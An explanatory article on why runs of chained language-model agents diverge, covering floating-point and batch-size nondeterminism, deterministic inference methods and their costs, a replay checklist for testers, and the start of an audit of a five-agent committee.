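# How small perturbations amplify through chains of interacting language model agents

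## What can differ between two runs of the same chain of agents

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly reads messages and the results of earlier actions and writes the next message or action. Companies and researchers now often connect several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Two runs of such a chain on the same task can end differently, and the cause may be very small, such as a rounding difference inside a processor, a synonym in the instructions or a different agent speaking first. Researchers study where these differences come from, whether they grow or die out along the chain, and when they change the final decision. This matters for safety testing because testers who run a chain only once see just one of the outcomes it might produce.

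### From text to scores to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given all the tokens so far (the context), it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

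Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens. "Look up the order" has a logit of 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. A formula called softmax turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

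Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5 the leading token's probability rises to 0.869. At T = 2 it falls to 0.453, and that of "deny the request" rises from 0.019 to 0.079. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across the tokens without changing the logits.

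The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, then draws one at random according to these probabilities. Its random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called the seed. The four probabilities can be laid end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1. If the generator's next number is 0.50, it falls in the first segment and the agent looks up the order; if it is 0.70, it falls in the second and the agent escalates. The same seed gives the same numbers, so even sampled text is repeatable if the logits are also the same.

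Putting T = 0 into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software treats temperature 0 as an instruction to take the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers. Users can't choose it for every model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. For Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter accepts a temperature setting but silently ignores it, so a user may believe that decoding is greedy when it isn't.

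The program adds each token the decoder picks to the end of the context, and the model then computes new logits for the next token. Suppose two runs have written the same forty tokens, and then one writes "escalate" where the other writes "look". From the forty-second token on, the model is working from two different texts, and nothing in the procedure makes them match again. The first point at which two runs produce different tokens is called the branch. The runs can continue in many different ways after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

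### One agent, a pipeline, a committee

An agent runs a second loop around the loop that generates tokens. In each step, the model writes text, a program called a parser extracts an action from it, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes into the context for the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop.

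A changed token usually changes a phrase in a chat, but it may change what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal's support agent may look up the order in one run and pass the customer to someone else in another. A data agent that asks a database for "active or pending" customers instead of "active" ones gets back a different set of records. The agents in the two runs then work from different facts as well as different wording.

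Three arrangements recur in the research. The simplest is a single agent with tools, which normally keeps everything it has read and written in one growing context.

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of earlier ones. In Anthropic's research system, which roughly has this shape, a lead agent plans and divides the question, several subagents search in parallel, the lead agent combines their findings, and a last agent matches the claims to their sources. Later agents often see only what earlier ones pass on. In an order-lookup example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, the main agent receives 50 to 100 tokens in place of a full order history. A summary this short leaves out most of the text, and with it most differences between two runs. But if a difference does get into the summary, the agent that receives it cannot see the original and has little to check it against.

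A committee is a group of agents that discuss a question over several rounds and then reach a joint decision. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes one with five agents and 20 rounds. At each turn, an agent writes free text plus a structured line that records, among other things, how strongly it favours each of three options. Both go into a shared transcript, which the next agent reads. Speaking order matters because an agent can read only what was written before its turn. Later agents may ignore a changed token in the transcript, correct it, repeat it or base a preference on it.

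For all three arrangements, the full record of a run (prompts, generated tokens, tool results and messages, in order) is its trajectory.

### Where a small difference can enter

A perturbation is a small change that should not affect the answer. It can enter a chain of agents in five main places.

| Where it enters | Example | What a tester must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (a + b) + c rounds to a slightly different number than a + (b + c), and a logit shifts | Hardware, software versions, order of operations |
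| Sampling seed | A new random number picks another token from the same probabilities | Seed and sequence of draws |
| Prompt wording | "Requests a refund" in place of "asks for her money back" | Exact text, down to spaces and line breaks |
| Order | Option B comes before option A, or another agent speaks first | Order of options and of speakers |
| Tools and servers | A search returns the same pages in another order, or a time-out causes a retry | Recorded tool results, model version |

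Differences in arithmetic are usually too small to matter. In the toy example, the top token leads the runner-up by a margin of 1.15, which a rounding difference in the sixth decimal place cannot overturn. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, the same rounding difference can determine which one a greedy decoder picks.

People who use a model over the internet control few of these conditions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intended variation of temperature sampling from unintended variation, which arises when requests go to different processors or when other requests in the same batch affect the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds changes in driver and library versions, and model updates that a provider releases under the same name. A seed fixes the random draws, but it does not prevent these other changes or, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, stop a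 webpage from changing between two runs.

For two of the rows, someone has to judge whether the difference "should not matter". A reworded prompt is a perturbation only if it keeps the original meaning. A tool result that differs because the facts have changed is not a perturbation. For example, if the order has shipped since the last run, a different answer may be the right one.

### Repeating a run and withstanding a small change

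Shimao and Khern-am-nuai distinguish exact replay from local stability. Exact replay means that running the same input again gives the identical trajectory. Local stability means that slightly different inputs lead to nearly the same trajectory or decision.

A group of agents can have exact replay without local stability. Suppose a committee of agents decides on refunds, and its operators have fixed the machine, the software and the seed. A hundred runs on one case produce identical transcripts, each ending in a refusal. A clerk then changes "asks for her money back" to "requests a refund", and a hundred runs on the new text produce identical transcripts that end in approval. The reverse is also possible, since an agent that samples at a high temperature may never write the same paragraph twice and still approve the refund every time, under every wording.

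A hundred identical reruns of a deterministic system therefore amount to one observation. They confirm that the system repeats, but do not show how it would respond to slightly different wording. Exact replay is still useful as a control. Without it, a tester who rewords a case and gets a new decision cannot tell from that one pair of runs whether the rewording changed the decision or whether it would have changed on a rerun with the original wording.

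### Sensitive dependence, and where text departs from it

Mathematicians knew of this combination of perfect repetition and instability long before there were language models. A system is deterministic if a given state always leads to the same later history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) warns against equating this with predictability: in some deterministic systems, among them the simplified weather model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, two almost identical starting states lead to very different histories. This property is sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In its standard form the difference grows exponentially:

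difference after t steps ≈ initial difference × e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ (lambda), is the average rate at which a difference grows per step. With λ = 0.1, a difference doubles about every seven steps, and a difference of one millionth reaches size one after about 138 steps. With a negative λ, differences shrink. Because λ is an average, growth can vary a good deal from step to step. The encyclopedia gives the example of an error that grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third, and then grows by factors of 4 and 2. After these five steps it is 32 times larger, which averages out to a doubling per step.

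The formula applies to language models by analogy. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats text generation as a system whose state is the entire context, with temperature as the noise level. Under this analogy, a difference between two runs is amplified if it grows from one step, round or agent to the next, and damped if it shrinks. But text differs from the textbook case in several ways.

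Because tokens are discrete, a perturbation under greedy decoding leaves the text unchanged if it is too small to change which token ranks first at any step. The difference between the two texts is then zero, which cannot grow by any factor. The perturbation persists only in the model's internal numbers until it changes a close choice between tokens, and the difference between the texts jumps. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call the first phase latent and attribute the poor fit of exponential curves to this pattern of waiting and jumping. The discrete tokens do cause the problem, since a true exponent can be computed if the model receives a blend of the candidate tokens instead of a single chosen one, as in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026).

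The usual measures of difference also have a maximum. A committee member's preferences over three options are shares that add up to one, so the distance between two runs' preferences is at most about 1.41, when one run puts everything on option A and the other puts everything on option B. A difference that starts at 0.1 can therefore grow only about fourteenfold. At λ = 0.1 per round, it would reach that maximum after about 26 rounds, and a slope fitted to data that included later rounds would understate the earlier growth. *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026) also describes some distances that shrink and then settle above zero.

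A third mismatch is that the exponent describes infinitesimal differences over very long histories, whereas the smallest possible rewording changes a whole character and a committee stops after a few dozen rounds. The context also grows with every token, so a run never returns to an earlier state, whereas the orbits of a classical system nearly do. According to the encyclopedia, an exponential can be fitted to any growth, so a good-looking fit proves little. Farid reports that nobody has yet measured the exponent of ordinary token-by-token generation.

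Researchers can measure a divergence slope, the rate at which the logarithm of the distance between runs rises per round. A positive slope means that the runs moved apart over the rounds observed. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) use such a slope for committees in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. They call it an operational index and do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

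### Three reasons why longer chains can vary more

Two runs are more likely to diverge the longer they are, because each token is another chance to do so. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand at every token, independent of what came before. Then about 10% of pairs will have diverged after 100 tokens, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Even if the runs in each pair move a fixed distance apart when they diverge and stay there, the average distance over many pairs still rises with length, because more pairs have diverged. A researcher who looks only at the average could mistake this rise for amplification. One remedy is to align the pairs at the points where they diverge and measure the distance from there.

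Amplification begins once two runs differ. For example, the first speaker in a committee may call option A "affordable" in one run and "fairly affordable" in the other. The second speaker in the first run then leans slightly further towards A than its counterpart in the second, the third cites both earlier speakers, and by the tenth round the two committees are arguing about different things. Whether the difference grows depends on later agents, which may just as well correct it, outvote it or forget it, so that the runs converge again.

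Runs can also differ in the mistakes that one agent passes to the next. For example, the first agent might write that a company was founded in 1987 instead of 1978, and later agents might copy the wrong year into a summary, a comparison and a recommendation. The mistake doesn't have to grow to reach the final output. It adds to the variation between runs if it occurs in only some of them, but comparing runs won't reveal a mistake that occurs in all of them. If each of ten agents has an independent 5% chance of introducing an error and none of them corrects any, about 40% of runs end with at least one. Farid notes that small early errors can also compound within a single model, because it continues text from its training data during training but continues its own text in use.

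Two runs can differ greatly without either containing a mistake. Anthropic's engineers observe that agents with identical starting points may take quite different but equally valid paths to a goal. They also report that minor changes cascade into large changes in behaviour and that errors compound. These observations come from practice and don't separate amplification from inherited mistakes.

Experiments can separate divergence, amplification and the passing on of mistakes, though each kind of experiment addresses a different one. When researchers run a single agent many times on one task, they learn how often its runs diverge and whether the outcome changes, but the final scores alone do not show whether the differences grew during the runs. Rewording the case given to a committee of agents and measuring the distance between runs after each round tests amplification more directly. To study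 how agents pass on mistakes, researchers plant a known error and check what each later agent does with it, which requires knowing the right answer as well as how far apart the runs are.

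## Making a run repeat exactly

Testers need exact replay as a control. Greedy decoding often doesn't provide it on a server that many people use at once, even though it should.

### Why greedy decoding varies on a shared server

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The computer rounds to that many digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

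Every logit depends on many long sums of this kind. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute them with small programs called kernels, which share the work among many cores. Adding the cores' results in the order they finish, which is unpredictable, requires a special operation that the computation from a context to its logits normally doesn't use. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same result to the last bit each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects this unpredictable order, an older explanation known as "concurrency + floating point", as the main cause of differences between runs.

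The newer explanation is that rounding depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. In a large batch, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a long sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add the subtotals at the end. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. Each calculation gives the same result every time it runs, but the two results differed by up to 1,669. The example was deliberately extreme, with individual products as large as about a million.

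Other people's traffic therefore sets the batch size, which sets the order of addition, and that order changes the last digits of the logits. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first. An operator who sent exactly the same set of requests again would get the same outputs, but a single user can't do this because they don't control other users' requests. Batch size also affects the logits on other kinds of processor.

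Agents add a complication because they send a growing context back to the model at every step. To avoid repeating work, servers cache intermediate results for the part they have already processed. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also changes the order in which numbers are added. A server that reads 100 tokens together and then generates 50 one by one adds in a different order from one that reads all 150 together. The output can therefore depend on what the server has cached as well as on who else is using it.

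Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. At the 103rd, 992 completions began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the variety must have come from differences that appeared later, since those 992 were still identical at that point. When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

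Different text often leads to the same answer. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. Its text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

### How the number format affects near-ties

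Most models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores seven binary digits after the leading 1. This gives 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so the numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are 16/128 = 0.125 apart.

Suppose an agent's next token is either "approve", with a logit of 20.06 before rounding, or "refuse", with 20.03. The nearest numbers that bfloat16 can store are 20.000 and 20.125, with the halfway point at 20.0625, so both logits round to 20.000 and tie. The software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which here might be "refuse". In a second run, a different order of addition raises the logit for "approve" by 0.005, to 20.065. This rounds to 20.125, and the agent chooses "approve" instead.

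In float16, another 16-bit format, the spacing in this range is 0.0156, and in the 32-bit format float32 it is about 0.000002. Either format would keep a gap of 0.03. Some serving software converts the final logits to float32, but that can't restore the precision lost to rounding in earlier layers.

Measurements match this arithmetic closely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 token choices, the top token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in float32. The smallest change observed in the gap between the top two logits was exactly eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, as expected from bfloat16's three fewer binary digits of precision. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps didn't change.

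They also found that a test can pass by luck. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of eight changed the gap at 53.5% of steps, while batches of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed the gap, so a tester who checked only that length would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't avoid the problem, because the probabilities also shift. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared four models on NVIDIA and Huawei processors. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably when the batch changed, and those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. The shifts were similar in size across the models. Fu and colleagues conclude that models probably differ in how much their text varies because some produce mid-range probabilities more often or write longer answers.

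### What changes in hardware do to test scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how these effects change benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations that testers might treat as equivalent, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500.

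| Format | AIME'24: accuracy, standard deviation | AIME'24: answer length, standard deviation | MATH500: accuracy, standard deviation | MATH500: answer length, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.04 points | 2,774 tokens |
| float16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 1.12 points | 2,090 tokens |
| float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 points | 139 tokens |

The largest figures, given in the abstract as "up to 9% variation" and a difference of 9,000 tokens, are standard deviations, so the gap between the highest and lowest configurations is larger. The test has only 30 problems, so each answer counts for 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation is about one point.

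That steadier average again hides how often the text changed. In bfloat16, more than 90% of the MATH500 problems produced different text in at least one configuration, compared with 2.2% in float32. Models that don't write out reasoning varied less. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 1.92 points on AIME'24 in bfloat16. But Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so the reasoning models also had many more chances to diverge.

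Float32 did not always reduce variation in sampled runs. With 64 samples per problem on AIME'24, the DeepSeek model's average scores varied slightly more across configurations in float32 than in bfloat16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems. They advise testers to sample repeatedly and report error bars, or to use float32 for a single greedy run.

### How rarely a tiny change matters

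These results raise the question of what happens to a rounding difference inside the model, before it reaches a token. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this by adding very small amounts to the numbers that represent the input in Llama-3.1-8B and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They then compared the model's internal state just before it computes the logits. They describe three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

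- In the constant regime, rounding removes the change completely and the state stays the same to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives rounding and grows from layer to layer. Rounding errors dominate the growth, so the direction of the original change makes little difference.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the model responds more strongly in some directions than in others, as its mathematics predicts.

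In float32, the first regime ended at changes of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ for the prompt examined most closely. Lower-precision formats move the boundaries between regimes to larger changes but don't remove them.

Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny steps, and most steps had no effect. Their instability measure divides the change in the internal state by the size of the step. Its median was exactly zero for both models, but its mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million because rare jumps were divided by tiny step sizes. The jumps were small, and the largest total movement of the internal state was between 0.0001 and 0.015.

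To see whether such jumps could change the output, Islam and colleagues altered the representation of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then tested a fine grid of points around it, all within 10⁻⁸ of it in either direction. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. The outcome is therefore practically unpredictable near a tie. The experiment doesn't show how often near-ties occur, because the researchers constructed this one. They expected the first token to have a clear lead for the unaltered sentence.

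Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains many failures of multi-agent systems. Their experiments don't test this, since each involves a single model working alone. A reworded message is also a far larger change than any they made, so their results are weak evidence of how a chain of agents would react to one.

### Four ways to remove the variation

#### Fixing the order of addition

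A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums to make them batch-invariant. The hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy, but use a different number of parts when the batch changes. The rewritten kernel uses a fixed part length, for example three parts of 256 with the remaining 232 tokens in a final part, so the grouping no longer depends on the batch.

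Later systems reach the same goal with less rewriting. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the software picks a kernel to suit the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine that choice. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with dummy entries to a standard shape, which works because most kernels treat every position in a batch of a given size alike. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape without changing the arithmetic.

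#### Calculating more precisely

Float32 makes near-ties much rarer, but it doesn't guarantee an exact replay because the order of addition still varies. Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of the examples diverged, but it doesn't guarantee an exact replay either.

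#### Checking and rolling back

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, then recomputes them together in a block of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the user. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token at that point and discards the rest. It also overwrites the stored intermediate results, since these can differ even where the tokens match.

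The method relies on mismatches being rare, and in tests with Llama-3.1-8B more than half of the requests needed no correction. Checking output in longer blocks takes less computation, but a failed check wastes more work. The server regenerated 6.8% of its output with blocks of 32 tokens and 46.4% with blocks of 256. Users can request determinism for a safety test while other requests on the same server run at full speed.

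#### Training the model to be more decisive

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models with a penalty whenever the top two logits were too close. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining token changes occurred at the same typical gap as before, 0.125, and the benefit didn't carry over to programming problems. Fine-tuning also produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to evaluate the existing one.

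#### What each one costs

| Source | Method and setting | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First batch-invariant kernels, Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short completions (55 before an improvement to attention) |
| Gond and colleagues | Deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, Llama-3.1-8B | 24–36% less output per second |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, on four GPUs | 1.67–10.3 times the usual time per token |
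| Xin and colleagues | Detent on the same machines | 1.04–1.17 times the usual time per token |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape in vLLM, two Qwen3 models | 5.4–6.9% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | LLM-42, one request in 11 deterministic | About 2% less output per second |

These figures come from different models, loads and software versions, so they give only a rough ranking. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues found that this mode ran 1.76 times as fast in their recent version of SGLang as in the older one that LLM-42 was built on. Some of their highest ratios come from servers so overloaded that the queue kept growing. When they kept the load on two of the deterministic setups within capacity, each still took at least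 twice as long as Detent.

Xin and colleagues also retested LLM-42 and found it slower than Detent for live traffic, by 15–20% when 2% of requests needed determinism and by a factor of four to five when all of them did. On long documents without live traffic, LLM-42 was slightly faster as long as at most a fifth of the requests were deterministic. An evaluation in which every call has to repeat is therefore the least favourable case for LLM-42.

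### What testers can use in late 2026

People who run open-weight models on their own machines can turn on exact replay, which in vLLM means setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, along with several dozen tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The mode can remove changes that matter for safety. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, it cut the number of changed labels from 22 to 0 among 55 cases that the researchers had picked as likely to change.

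The mode has also had faults. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a test that sometimes failed on NVIDIA L4 GPUs even with the mode on. Testers should therefore check that runs repeat exactly on the machines they will use for the evaluation.

SGLang's equivalent is the option --enable-deterministic-inference. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it also covers sampling above temperature 0 if each request includes a seed, and it comes with a test that should report one unique output. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs repeated when every request in the batch sampled by temperature alone, but changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. This could affect a committee whose members use different settings on one server.

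Commercial services promise less:

- OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that outputs "will mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and a code called the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI updates its infrastructure, which may happen a few times a year.
- Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, warns that responses can vary even when seed and fingerprint match.
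- Anthropic's reference for its Ruby software library notes that results aren't fully deterministic at temperature 0.
- Cohere offers a seed, but its documentation says that model updates may invalidate it.

OpenAI's seed parameter may be of little use for agents. According to a 2025 forum thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, it works only in the older Chat Completions interface. GPT-6.2 supports that interface but can call tools only through the newer Responses API, according to OpenAI's changelog for November 17, 2026. Greedy decoding may not be available either, because users in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, report that the GPT-5 models accept only the default temperature.

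Someone testing agents on these services can't count on an exact replay. They can still save all the responses and feed them back through the rest of the program. This helps find faults in the parser or the tools, but it doesn't test the model again.

### A checklist for exact replay

Hydari and Iqbal recommend controlling each layer of an agent separately. Combined with the findings above, their advice gives the following list.

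Pin:

- the model's exact weights and number format
- the serving software's version, its deterministic mode and its attention kernel
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model is divided among them
- temperature, top-p, length limit and seed for each request, and the same kind of sampling for everything on the server
- the speaking order, the parser's version, and the rules for retries and time-outs
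- tool results, from recordings or a frozen copy of the database or website

Log:

- the complete context of every model call as the model received it, with tool descriptions, memory and retrieved documents
- the generated tokens, with the probabilities of the top two at each step, since runs tend to part where these are close
- context length, batch size and use of the cache, if the server reports them
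- the model version and system fingerprint that a commercial service returns, with the date

Before the experiment, the tester should run some cases twice under identical conditions, then again alongside other requests, at several lengths, and with the cache empty and full. Recorded tool results work only as long as the agent makes the same calls. If it makes a new call, there is no recorded result to return, and the tester should count the run as diverged.

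A perfect replay holds only for one setup. Xin and colleagues compared Detent with SGLang's deterministic mode on the same model and the same mathematics problems. At the two heavier loads, each system repeated its own text exactly, yet one scored 94.2% and the other 93.6%. The difference is small enough to be chance, and neither order of addition is more correct than the other. A tester who fixes the order selects one of the runs the model could have produced, and in the Feynman test there were at least 80. The tester can't learn from the replay whether that run is typical. The replay also doesn't establish local stability, since a reworded case may still lead to another decision.

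## Finding the token at which two runs part

Once a run repeats exactly, a tester can change one thing and compare the two token records from the start to find the first token that differs. The tester also needs the logits to explain why the runs branched there, because most branches occur where two tokens were almost tied.

### When an internal difference changes a token

Under greedy decoding, a small shift in the logits has no visible effect until a competing token overtakes the leader. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. The choice changes if, for some competitor:

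competitor's shift − leader's shift > leader's logit − competitor's logit

Suppose the logit for "approve" is 0.03 higher than the logit for "refuse". If both rise by 0.5, the agent still approves. If "approve" falls by 0.02 and "refuse" rises by 0.02, "refuse" leads by 0.01 and the agent refuses. A small shift that changes the gap between the logits can therefore reverse a decision that a much larger shift, applied equally to both, would leave unchanged.

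Du and colleagues gave 100 school mathematics problems to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, once in bfloat16 and once in float16. The text differed on 59 problems. Rounding errors inside the model were about as large on the 41 problems where the text agreed, so their size didn't explain the difference. The margin between the top two tokens explained much more, since in 30 of the 59 cases they were exactly tied in bfloat16 where the texts diverged. When the researchers recomputed the final logits in float32 wherever the margin was below 0.001, which was about 1% of steps, the number of matching texts rose from 41 to 63. In the other 29 cases the margin was above that threshold, and they attribute those divergences to errors that had built up in earlier layers.

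Changes in batch size produce the same pattern. In one float16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 62 of 32,640 token choices changed. All 62 had a margin below 0.05, so a narrow margin signals a possible branch. But 4.3% of all choices had margins that narrow, and more than 95% of those stayed the same.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the intermediate results that five models stored when running in a batch with those from a reference run. Before the two runs branched, the difference stayed low, with no measurable growth from token to token. At the branch it jumped 12- to 82-fold, because the runs were now processing different tokens.

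They then corrected the token and its stored results at each branch and let the model continue. In the four models they tested this way, an average of 0.9 to 2.4 corrections per response made the whole text match the reference, so a few tokens had caused all the later differences. In four of the five models, the reference run's token was always among the batched run's top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this was true of only 77% of branches, so recording the top two logits won't always capture the alternative.

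### How length alone makes a branch likely

The chance of a branch depends on how often near-ties occur and how far the margins move. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a simple approximation:

share of tokens that change ≈ density of margins near zero × average movement of the margin / 2

Suppose 1% of tokens have a margin between 0 and 0.1, a density of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 per unit of margin. If a perturbation moves margins by 0.002 on average, about 0.1 × 0.002 / 2 = 0.0001 of the tokens change, or one in 10,000. The formula divides by two because only half of the movements bring the runner-up closer.

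The formula assumes that movements are small, equally likely in either direction and unrelated to the margin. It also leaves out exact ties, which even the slightest change can break. Such ties are common in bfloat16. Across 19 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Felicio found them at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps.

A chance of one in 10,000 sounds negligible, but a committee writes a lot of text. Five agents that each write 200 tokens in each of 20 rounds produce 20,000 tokens. If every token has the same independent chance of changing, the probability that two runs stay identical is:

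(1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ e⁻² ≈ 0.14

About 86% of pairs would therefore branch at some point, and half of all pairs would do so by about token 6,900, even if no difference ever grew after a branch.

Measured rates can be much higher. Chu and colleagues found that 0.3–1.3% of tokens changed when the batch changed. They counted only tokens before the first branch in each pair of runs, since a later mismatch may be due to the different context. At a constant 0.3%, half of all pairs would branch within about 230 tokens, and the probability of 20,000 identical tokens would be below 10⁻²⁶. These figures apply to ordinary bfloat16 servers, whereas with exact replay and an unchanged input the chance of branching is zero.

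The chance of a change varies from token to token, since the risk lies mostly in near-ties. Within a single discussion, this variation makes little difference to the probability of an identical run. If ten tokens each have a 20% chance of changing and the other 19,990 have none, that probability is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, close to the 0.14 above. Differences between cases matter more. Suppose half of a tester's cases never branch and the other half have a two in 10,000 chance of branching at each token. The average is still one in 10,000, but about 51% of pairs stay identical instead of 14%. Testers should therefore count the pairs that branch rather than calculate the number from an average rate.

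A single agent that writes 20,000 tokens runs the same risk as the committee. If committees branch more often than single agents in an experiment, it may be because they write more.

### The audit of a committee

In November 2026, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai published an audit that traces a perturbation from inside a model to a committee's decision. The committee had five agents, which had names but no assigned roles, and all ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding. They advised a government on how to provide universal health coverage under a spending cap. The options were a single public payer, a public plan alongside subsidised private ones, and several regulated insurers with strict price controls.

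#### Disturbing one token at a time

The researchers first replayed each model call without changing anything, and disturbed the call only if this "no-op" replay reproduced every token. All 1,280 no-op replays in the main experiment matched.

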